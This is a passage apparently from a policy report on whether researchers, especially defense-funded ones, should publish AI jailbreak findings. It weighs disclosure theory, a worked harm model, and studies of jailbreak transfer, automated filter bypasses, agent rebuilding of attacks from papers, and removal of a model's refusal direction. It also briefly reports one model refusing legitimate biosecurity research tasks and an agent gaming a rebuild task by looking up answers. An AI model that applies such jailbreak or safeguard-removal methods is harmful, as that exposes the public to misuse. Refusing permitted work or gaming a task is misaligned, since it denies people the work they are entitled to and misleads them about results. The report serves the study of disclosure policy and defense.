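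The case for openness is weaker when a flaw can't be fixed, and Swire largely concedes this. If defenders have patched every hole they can and one remains, disclosing it shows more attackers how to get in "without suggesting any improvements in the defense". He gives the example of periods in history when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. He allows in a footnote that disclosing such a flaw might make a breakthrough in defense slightly more likely, but says the extra attacks in the meantime would do great harm.

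Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are in roughly this position. One can still argue for telling the public, because people can protect themselves from a flaw without removing it. A hospital can stop using the model for patient records, and a developer can decide not to release the weights of a more capable successor. But they usually need to know only that the attack works, and don't need the attack itself. The argument therefore supports publishing a paper without code, at least when the jailbreak is complicated enough that withholding the code protects anyone.

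AI has also shortened the time between a paper and a working tool. When a paper leaves out the code, a coding agent can now do much of the programming from the text, run the result and correct its own mistakes. It can also help a script kiddie get past a step that fails. Defenders have coding agents too, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that AI changes their position only when they can "absorb findings and ship fixes", and that it mostly helps other defenders learn about problems sooner. A company that hosts its own model may be able to do both, but a small clinic that runs a two-year-old open-weight model probably can't.

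This makes it more important to fix a flaw before publishing the attack. It is a much weaker argument for permanent secrecy, because the same agents help attackers find unpublished flaws.

### Swire's model

Swire reduces the problem to how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Each can be low or high, which produces four cases.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
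|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure matters little to either side | Open source: publish |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders and try to keep it from everyone else |

Whether attackers gain much depends on what they could learn without the disclosure. Swire's 2001 draft illustrates this with a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but a trespasser who survives knows where it is and can tell friends. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it and can't pass on what they learn. None of these conditions holds for firewalls, mass-market software or encryption systems. Attackers can try them repeatedly with almost no effort, see what works and post the answer online.

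Defenders gain most from disclosure when there are many of them and nobody can reach the friendly ones privately or order them to install a fix. An army, by contrast, has little need to publish because it knows who its people are and can give them orders.

Applied to AI, the model leads to different conclusions for different findings. A public chatbot is even easier to probe than a firewall because anyone with an account can try thousands of requests, read every answer and share the successes. Secrecy about a simple jailbreak therefore probably won't last, which suggests the open source or information sharing case, depending on how hard the jailbreak was to find. An attack on a battlefield system of the kind SABER tests belongs in the military case because the enemy gets few attempts, each may be costly, and one organization controls all copies of the system.

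Control evasions are harder to place. Swire observed that a trespasser who sees a comrade fall into a pit learns where it is, but a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing. He concluded that surveillance should stay more secret than other computer defenses. The software an operator uses to monitor an AI agent is like the camera, at least if it records suspicious behavior without blocking it. Someone trying to hide an agent's actions can't easily find the monitor's blind spots by experiment. A paper that lists them would help that person much more than one more chatbot jailbreak would, but other operators with similar monitors would also badly want to read it, so it fits the information-sharing case.

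The model is weaker because Swire ranks the quantities as high or low and gives no numbers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called it "semi-mathematical" for this reason. Two people who accept the model can still disagree about whether a given jailbreak helps attackers a little or a lot.

*Security by Obscurity*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, raises a different objection. It points out that cryptographers don't object to secrets. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system's safety should depend on a secret key and never on a secret method. People can easily replace a leaked key and can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, but they can't easily replace a method or calculate how long an attacker would need to work it out.

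By this standard, an unpublished jailbreak is a bad secret. If it leaks, the developer has to retrain the model or build a new filter, and nobody can calculate in advance how long attackers will take to find it. A developer may reasonably ask researchers to keep quiet for a month while it works on a repair, but it would be unwise to rely on their silence instead of making the repair.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

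Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe developed a framework specifically for AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), they ask whether publishing a piece of research adds more to attackers' abilities or to defenders'. For attackers, the answer depends on two things:

- **What they would know anyway.** If attackers would discover the method themselves or learn it from each other, publication adds little.
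- **What they can do with it.** Attackers have to notice the research, understand it and have the skill and equipment to apply it. Publishing code lowers this barrier.

Similar considerations apply to defenders, but knowing about an attack isn't enough to stop it. How much disclosure helps them also depends on how many more people will look for a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

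Ordinary software flaws tend to do well on the last two. A programmer can usually correct the mistake, and the company can send the correction to its customers over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing such flaws often favors defense. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security, along with the field's vocabulary, and that nobody can assume it holds for AI. They don't predict that publishing AI research generally favors attackers, but they advise AI researchers to study how other sciences handle hazardous findings before settling on their own rules.

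Under this framework, whether an AI model is hosted or open-weight seems to matter more than how clever the attack is. A solution for a hosted model reaches everyone more easily than one for ordinary software, because the developer changes its own servers and customers don't have to install anything. It is less certain that an effective solution exists, since retraining may stop the published version of a jailbreak but leave close variants working. Experiments described later in this report address this problem. With an open-weight model, even a perfect solution would not reach most existing copies. An altered road sign is a mixed case, because a carmaker can update its software but may not have a defense that works against the next altered sign.

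### The staged release of GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and fake social media posts, so it released the model in stages. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

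This resembles an embargo, and Shevlane and Dafoe count it among the practices AI researchers borrowed from computer security. During an ordinary embargo, someone writes a patch. With GPT-2, the weakness was people's tendency to believe fluent text, which a programmer could not fix, so the most defenders could do was study the problem, build detectors and warn the public.

During those nine months, OpenAI shared larger versions of GPT-2 with four research organizations. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better samples. A center at the Middlebury Institute adapted the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on by itself.

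The stages also helped OpenAI predict the effect of the next release. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI felt more comfortable releasing the full model. Staging works this way only if the smaller version is capable enough for defenders to learn about the larger one from it, but too weak to do much damage itself.

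It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI saw "no strong evidence of misuse", but that could mean that the delay worked, that criminals had little use for the model, or that OpenAI missed the misuse, since it admitted it couldn't know of every threat. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so a determined attacker could probably have got a similar model elsewhere.

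Researchers can't release a smaller version of a jailbreak in the same way. They could instead announce first that it exists and how often it works, then explain the method, and publish the code last. But for a simple jailbreak, a skilled reader might learn where to look from the first announcement.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms, three of which are especially relevant to attack research.

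A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or, in AI, the exact input that jailbreaks a model. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a competent person can develop without the details. Sometimes that person only needs to learn that a thing is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Attackers have a huge number of possible methods to consider, so a respected paper that ranks them shortens the search.

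Leaving the code out of a paper reduces the data hazard but not the other two. Classifying the research can also backfire. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often does, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. For example, if a laboratory that usually publishes its jailbreaks suddenly stops, competitors and foreign intelligence services may conclude that it has found something important.

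Bostrom also describes an enemy hazard, in which information makes an adversary stronger. His main example is military research. A country develops a weapon, its enemy copies or steals the design, and in the next war "we battle our own inventions". He suggests that a country with a large lead may sometimes be safer if it advances more slowly, because secrets may leak faster as the gap widens. A defense agency that funds attack research therefore takes some risk even if it intends to keep the results secret.

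Bostrom's catalogue of the ways information can do harm doesn't settle whether to publish, because he left aside how common or serious those harms are compared with the benefits. He ends with two opposite responses and doesn't choose between them. Society could decide which fields to promote and which to hold back, with outsiders involved because scholars favor their own fields. Or it could stay committed to free inquiry, accept the resulting harm, and refuse exceptions because each one makes the next easier. He also notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. The catalogue is most useful as a check on lazy reasoning, such as the claim that discussing a published jailbreak can't do any further harm.

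### A worked example with invented numbers

A little arithmetic shows how much these arguments depend on facts that are hard to get. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose researchers find a jailbreak in a hosted model. Let *p* be the chance that attackers already have it. If they do, they cause harm at a constant rate of one harm-day per day until the developer fixes the model. If they don't, there is no harm until someone publishes the jailbreak. The expected harm in harm-days is then the chance that attackers have the jailbreak multiplied by the number of days until the fix.

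If the team publishes the jailbreak immediately, the probability *p* that attackers have it is 1, but public pressure produces a fix in 7 days. If the team tells no one, *p* is 0.2 and the developer takes 180 days to find and fix the flaw by itself. If the team reports the jailbreak privately, *p* is still 0.2, the developer fixes the flaw in 30 days, and the team then publishes. The same jailbreak in an open-weight model has no fix, so the harm continues for as long as people use the model, say 365 days.

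| Model | What the researchers do | Chance attackers have it | Days | Expected harm-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Publish immediately | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Hosted | Keep it secret | 0.2 | 180 | 36 |
| Hosted | Report privately, publish after the fix | 0.2 | 30 | 6 |
| Open-weight | Publish immediately | 1 | 365 | 365 |
| Open-weight | Keep it secret | 0.2 | 365 | 73 |

For the hosted model, secrecy is by far the worst choice. It would beat immediate publication only if *p* were below about 4%. Private reporting is the best choice, but only by a small margin, and small changes reverse the result. Immediate publication is better if *p* is above about 23%, or if developers often miss the deadline. Suppose the team always publishes on day 30, and a developer that misses this deadline fixes the flaw 7 days later. Those cases cause 13 harm-days instead of 6, so private reporting loses its advantage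 once more than one developer in seven is late.

For the open-weight model, publication causes five times as much expected harm as secrecy (365 harm-days versus 73). But these figures count only the existing model, and publication might help developers protect later ones. If each later model would otherwise have the same flaw for a year, at the same 20% risk, publication would have to protect four of them to offset the extra 292 harm-days. That is conceivable because developers release models so often. However, a private report could protect some of the same models without causing the 365 harm-days, so the main argument for publishing is that it could inform developers whom the researchers don't know or can't reach.

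The constant rate of harm is the least realistic assumption. Publication probably attracts more attackers. If they make each day five times as harmful, immediate publication results in 35 harm-days for the hosted model, almost the same as the 36 under secrecy. But attackers who lack the jailbreak today may find it later. If there is an even chance that they find it halfway through the 180 days, the total under secrecy rises to 72 harm-days.

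Nobody knows most of these inputs for AI attacks. Researchers have measured how often separate people find the same software flaw, which gives a rough estimate of *p* for ordinary software, and experiments show how long some AI attacks keep working. It is harder to estimate how many people would misuse a particular jailbreak or how much damage they would do. For a universal jailbreak, a very rare catastrophe could outweigh everything in the table. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying disagreements than for settling them. People who favor publication usually believe that attackers know a lot and that companies repair things only under pressure, while those who favor secrecy usually believe the reverse or doubt that a repair is possible.

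### What a defense sponsor changes

So far the researchers alone have decided whether to publish. A defense agency that funds the work has its own interests and may have the power to restrict its release.

The power to restrict is most valuable where the military is the only user. If a flaw affects one targeting system, the agency can tell everyone who needs to know and order them to install the fix, so the public loses little. With a commercial model, the same power can be harmful. Suppose the team needs approval to warn the developer, as it would under the DFARS clause, and approval takes 60 days. With the invented numbers above, the delay raises the harm under private reporting from 6 harm-days to 18, which is worse than immediate publication. Swire expected government agencies to keep more secret than is good for society because they don't face a market test. His argument supports limits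 on a sponsor's veto, especially an exception for warning developers.

The sponsor may also want to use the attack. An agency that spies on foreign AI systems, or plans to disable them in a war, loses a tool when the developer fixes the flaw. This is a reason for secrecy, and it could be a good one if an enemy's weapons run on the same open-weight model. But secrecy also leaves the model's other users vulnerable. In the example, keeping the jailbreak in the hosted model secret causes 30 more harm-days than reporting it privately, and the agency would have to gain more than that from using it. The agency is a poor judge of this because, much like Swire's monopolist, it gets the benefit while hospitals and companies bear most of the harm. That is a reason to let someone other than the sponsor decide.

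If the agency runs the vulnerable model itself, its interests are closer to those of other customers, and it wants the developer to know quickly. It may also want a longer embargo, because military copies can sit on separate networks where updates arrive late. If the public version is fixed after 30 days and the military version after 90, publication on day 30 leaves the military copies vulnerable for two months. The risk depends on who can reach them. A separate network keeps out most attackers, but an AI system that reads captured documents or intercepted messages takes in text that an enemy wrote. This interest supports a delay with an end date, but not secrecy after the agency's own copies are safe.

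Public money is usually an argument for openness. Taxpayers paid for the research, and many of them depend on the same commercial models as the military. Publication also lets Congress and other scientists judge the quality of the research. Opponents can fairly point out that taxpayers also pay for weapons designs they will never see. Criminals could also use a published jailbreak to steal from the taxpayers who funded it. Public funding creates a strong claim to some account of the results, such as which models failed and how often, but a weaker claim to the code.

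The size of the grant also matters because it affects *p*. If a student finds a jailbreak in an afternoon, some attackers have probably found it too, and there is little to gain from hiding it for long. Criminals are less likely to have made a discovery that took an AI Forge team's whole budget and computing power, although a foreign intelligence service might have. A delay is therefore often easiest to justify for the findings that depend most on a defense agency's money.

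## Experiments on whether published attacks spread, last and get fixed

The worked example used invented numbers to estimate harm. Experiments can measure some of the real ones, such as how many models a published attack works on, how long it keeps working and how quickly a reader can rebuild it from a paper. Most of these experiments report an attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model helps with when researchers use the attack.

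### Attacks that carry over between models

An attack transfers if it works on models other than the one its inventors built it on.

The best-known demonstration comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), one of the teams with military sponsors. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they used a program to search for strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. The program needs access to a model's parameters, so they ran it on small open-weight models, using 25 harmful requests. They then tried the strings on 388 new requests and on commercial models whose parameters they couldn't see.

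| Model | Success rate without the attack | Success rate with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |

The last column counts an attack as successful if any of the team's strings worked, and a real attacker could also try them all. The team suspected that OpenAI's models did badly because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and released their code with the paper.

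The same method transfers poorly to newer models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates of 98% on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated attempts raised the last two figures only to 15% and 2%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports similar results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Attack strings built on a small Qwen model worked 25% to 36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), doctored images built on a small open-weight model raised the success rate on GPT-5 only from 24% to 26% and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

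Surprisingly, the attack still worked on GPT-3.5 almost every time in a test published three years after OpenAI heard about it in 2023, even though OpenAI can change the model on its own servers. The protection seems to have come with the newer models, so customers who stayed on GPT-3.5 never got it. For a hosted model, the number of days until a fix may therefore measure how long customers take to switch to a newer model.

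Other kinds of attack transfer better. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks built on a mid-sized open-weight model worked 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 33% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published jailbreaks on ten models under identical conditions, and 20 of them succeeded at least half the time on six or more models.

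But success rates in the same test varied widely between attacks. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 30% of the time on average, but the rate for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looked very safe with an average of 9%, but one attack succeeded against it 82% of the time. A developer who tries only a few published attacks can easily miss one that works, which is a fairly good argument for letting developers see all of them.

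### Old techniques and new safeguards

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured how far an attacker can get with public knowledge alone. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. The test requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The team counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, a narrower meaning than usual.

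| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These were the four companies' flagship models at the time. The team mostly adapted public techniques instead of copying prompts, because companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying mechanism still works in new wording. In Bostrom's terms, the data hazard from a published jailbreak (the exact prompt) fades fairly quickly, while the idea hazard (the mechanism) lasts much longer. A team that publishes the idea but withholds the exact prompt is therefore withholding the part that would have stopped working fairly quickly anyway.

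The zeros don't mean that the other two models are secure. FAR.AI left out attacks that improve with each try by learning from a model's responses, since these cost more to run. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the leading developers, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 it compared two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The testers broke the older system in 10 minutes because a public attack already worked on it, but they needed more than seven hours to break the newer one and had to invent an attack. They had also broken every other system they had tested.

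The two systems had different safeguards, and the older one might also have fallen quickly to a new attack, so the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours doesn't measure the value of a published attack. The comparison shows more clearly that a developer can make public attacks useless if it spends enough on defense. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute's team, credits the improvement to company investment rather than smarter models. That investment is uneven, since one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies calls the time needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking.

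The UK AI Security Institute has also automated some of this work. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an attack on two of the strongest filters in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's filter for GPT-5. Human testers had spent over 3,700 hours on Anthropic's system and fully broken it once. The automated attack found universal jailbreaks for about $330 against Anthropic's filter and $210 against OpenAI's.

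Those prices leave out the months of research behind the method. They also depend on the companies not banning the accounts that sent 660,000 and 800,000 queries, and an ordinary user who triggered the filter that often would probably lose the account. Still, a delay makes the most sense for an attack like this, which takes a lot of work to discover but little money to run.

Published defenses have held up even worse than published attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them published with attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored its attacks to each defense and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Two defenses against prompt injection had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks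 but let through more than 95% of the tailored ones. The team deliberately gave its attackers plenty of computing power and tested each defense separately. A company that combines several defenses and bans suspicious accounts could be much harder to attack than these results suggest.

### Repairs and what they cost

Private reporting worked better than immediate publication in the worked example only because the developer used the time to fix the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, a researcher could report a few samples and the company could stop variants nobody has written yet. Google disagrees, saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave runs FAR.AI and knows the field well, but his article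 with Barton-Cooper has no figures for how many variants such a fix stops or how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake.

The indirect evidence is mixed. He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, told developers about a new jailbreak that had worked about 81% of the time on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a follow-up after that disclosure, it worked 38% of the time on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, while four older attacks failed every time. OpenAI may have acted on the warning, or the new model may have had better safeguards anyway. He and Li released their code while still working with the developers on countermeasures, so this was at best a partial embargo.

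FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok also suggests that repairs can work in one field without working in others. Its expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so.

Some repairs have to happen outside the model. The UK AI Security Institute warned Anthropic and OpenAI before it announced its automated attack, and both built specific countermeasures. The institute doubts that better filters alone will be enough, because its attack is a general method for finding weak spots, including new ones. It recommends that companies watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, which is possible only for a company that hosts the model and sees the traffic.

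A broader block also catches more legitimate work. The institute points out that a field of misuse with few harmless applications may be easier to defend without hurting ordinary users. By that reasoning, a company can refuse nearly everything about spreading a pathogen and affect few legitimate users, but if it refuses everything that resembles hacking, it loses the security staff who test their own networks. Fang and colleagues found that jailbreaks written as code or in other structured formats worked 65% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, which may reflect this trade-off. They suggest that a commercial assistant has to accept such formats because its customers use them all day.

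Claude Fable 5, which withstood everything in FAR.AI's test, also refused tasks from some legitimate researchers. The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wanted to test whether AI agents could rebuild biology software, but Fable 5 refused the tasks, so they had to use other models. This shows that a strict safeguard can hinder legitimate research, though one case can't establish how often that happens.

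The institute's findings change the worked example for open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filter around it. Many attackers therefore hardly need a jailbreak, and keeping one secret protects much less than the table implied. Secrecy still matters when the attacker doesn't run the model. For example, if a clinic runs its patient chatbot on an open-weight model, a stranger typing into the chatbot can't change the model's parameters.

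### Rebuilding an attack from the paper

Rebuilding a jailbreak's code from its paper now often takes very little effort. Fang and colleagues gave AI agents 30 published attacks and had them plan, write and check a working version of each. The agents took 28 minutes on average and needed no human help. On average, their versions' success rates were within 0.3 percentage points of the published rates, although individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above.

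The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks. For the other eight they had only the paper, and their versions succeeded between 75% and 96% of the time on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on average about four points below the published figures. The team also rebuilt five attacks both with and without the code. The average success rate was 86% with it and 67% without it. The code added only about 5 points for two of them, but 49 for one that depends on a lot of supporting software. The agents ran on models from late 2025, so the gap between versions built with and without code has probably shrunk.

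He and Li got a similar result with even less information. They gave a coding agent a short description of their attack's principles, and it built five working versions for roughly $3 each. The model behind the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, never refused.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the biology study that Fable 5 refused to join, comes closest to a direct test of withholding information. The researchers had coding agents rebuild tools using the training data and one graphics processor, with 12 hours and no internet access. Some agents got the full paper about a tool and others got only its abstract. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on a single measure, as a percentage of the original's performance.

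The abstract was often enough for the agents. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% on ProteinMPNN, a tool for designing protein sequences, from the abstract alone and 110% with the full paper. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82% with the abstract and 91% with the full paper. All four agents reached about 100% from the abstract alone on a molecular design tool whose code has never been public. The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool.

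None of the agents clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on it by looking up known protein structures, which was not the assignment. The successes should also be discounted somewhat, because the agents rebuilt only selected functions and may have remembered public code from their training. The team still warns that developers who restrict access to a tool may undermine the restriction by describing the tool in detail. The same probably applies to a laboratory that gives its attack code only to vetted applicants but explains the method in an open paper.

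AI agents can also turn reported software flaws into exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview did this for 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, with a two-hour limit. The testers had switched off standard defenses, and success rates fell substantially with the defenses on. Expertise also matters less than it did. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a non-expert who, in one weekend, used a coding agent to repeat a published kind of safeguard bypass on Evo 2, an open biology model. GovAI thinks the danger in that case is low because other public models already perform better.

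The UK AI Security Institute's automated jailbreak is the main counterexample. The institute withheld the code, the attack strings and some details of the algorithm. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. A good coding agent might have shortened that, but the attack is complicated and the description of the method was incomplete.

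Leaving the code out of a paper may delay an attacker by less than an hour if the jailbreak is simple. To delay attackers longer, a team has to leave out some of the explanation too, but then other scientists can't properly check the work.

### Is another jailbreak paper worth writing?

If publishing a jailbreak is almost the same as publishing a tool, the paper should teach people something. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay on the conference site ICLR Blogposts, argues that most such papers don't. It compares the field to ImageNet, an image recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores, because a typical jailbreak paper takes a well-known weakness, such as role-playing, and raises the success rate by a few points. The essay's evidence is that researchers still test models with the 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues and ignore its slightly better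 successors. It supports papers that break a defense claimed to be robust or that study a new kind of system.

The essay also includes some replies, one of which is that researchers are bad at judging in advance which of their papers will matter. Another is that incremental work trains people who may later do something important. The author largely accepts this but wishes they would train on better problems. Others say that systems are getting safer in practice. The author agrees but attributes most of the improvement to the extra components that companies add around closed models, and says that determined attackers still get through.

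Nasr and colleagues give a better reply, that only a fresh attack can test a defense. The 12 defenses had looked strong largely because their inventors had tried old prompts or generic attack programs on them. Nasr's team names the attack by Zou and colleagues as one of those programs, so its long use as a standard test, which the essay treats as a sign of quality, is also part of the problem. But the team broke the defenses by carefully fitting existing ideas to each target, which shows that a fresh test doesn't require a new technique. Nearly everything they did is compatible with the essay's argument, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

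Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, want academics to run repeatable tests on open models instead of chasing record success rates on proprietary ones. Over the previous decade, most new defenses for image models turned out to be flawed, often failing against standard attacks that already existed when the defenses appeared. Schwinn and colleagues fear that language model research will repeat this.

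That advice happens to favor the papers that are safest to publish. Researchers learn a good deal from an attack on a laboratory's experimental defense, and criminals gain little, because hardly anyone relies on the defense yet. With a slightly better jailbreak for a popular commercial model, researchers usually learn little and criminals gain more. To inform the public about such models, FAR.AI published its counts and costs, and it sent the full transcripts privately to the companies.

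### From success rates to harm

A success rate measures whether a model cooperates. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a cooperative answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success. FAR.AI required specific, actionable detail, but the people who checked its automated grading were not weapons experts. They judged whether an expert could meaningfully assess the answer, not whether it would work.

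*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, many of them from professional red-teamers, and reports that the stronger models lose little ability when jailbroken. A high success rate on a current model is therefore more worrying than the same rate was in 2023, when a jailbreak might also have made the model less capable.

A jailbreak's score also depends on the test questions. HarmBench, one of the question sets He and Li used, covers copyright violation and harassment as well as cybercrime. A jailbreak that scores 80% on such a mixture could work very well for reproducing song lyrics but give no useful help with anything lethal. For this reason, Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each type of harm separately.

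Laboratory conditions can exaggerate the danger, for example when testers use accounts that nobody will ban, but they can also understate it. Zou and colleagues had one author spend up to 30 seconds rewording each request that their attack had failed on with GPT-3.5, and nearly all the reworded requests worked. A real attacker has more than 30 seconds and may need only one good answer. Tests of control evasions have a similar weakness, because a result against one laboratory's monitoring is weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a company's.

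The experiments also can't measure how many people would misuse a published jailbreak, or what those people would have done without it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack and finds GPT-5.6 Sol too well defended can use a model with weaker safeguards. A new jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol then adds only the help that the other model can't provide. That is close to nothing for a routine phishing email, but it could account for nearly all of the harm from a task that only the most capable model can do. A success rate of 38% wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

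## Interpretability findings and their use in removing safeguards

In 2023, people who ran open-weight models were already retraining them to remove their refusals. In June 2024, an interpretability paper described a cheaper way to do this. The researchers published it openly and explained why. Others have since counted the altered models that people share, so we can check that reasoning against what happened.

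### One direction in 13 models

As a language model processes a request, it represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers call a particular pattern across the list a direction. Earlier studies had found directions for concepts such as truth and sentiment. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request.

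"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identified a direction in the internal activations of each of 13 open-weight chat models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. With the direction added, a version of Google's Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Since the effect worked both ways, the direction almost certainly helps to cause refusals and doesn't just accompany them.

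The team could also make the change permanent with little harm to the model's other abilities. The largest model in each family lost at most 1.4 percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, though all of them did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness. An altered Qwen model complied with 79% of 159 harmful requests. An altered Llama 2 model of the same size complied with 23% of them when given its usual safety instructions, but 80% without those instructions.

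Later work found that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they correspond to distinct directions with a shared core. One study summarized in *Minionese* (2026) separated a model's recognition that a request is harmful from its decision to refuse. The single-direction account was still accurate enough for people to use it to remove safeguards.

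Arditi and colleagues defended publication in the paper itself, noting that anyone could already undo a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. They acknowledged that their method was simpler and cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, but thought it only "marginally lowers the bar" and doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing open-weight models. They also thought policymakers needed a scientific consensus about how weak current safeguards are. They released their code. Two nonprofit sources, the Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support, funded the work, so no defense agency was in a position to object.

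### How many altered models people share

Users named the new method abliteration. Most of the altered models are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) give counts of these models. So do *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the security company 10a Labs, and an NPR news report, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

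| Count | Latest data | What it includes | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models without working safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | About 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages containing words such as "uncensored" | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models altered to remove safeguards, published since January 2024 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not given |
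| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000 | Not given |

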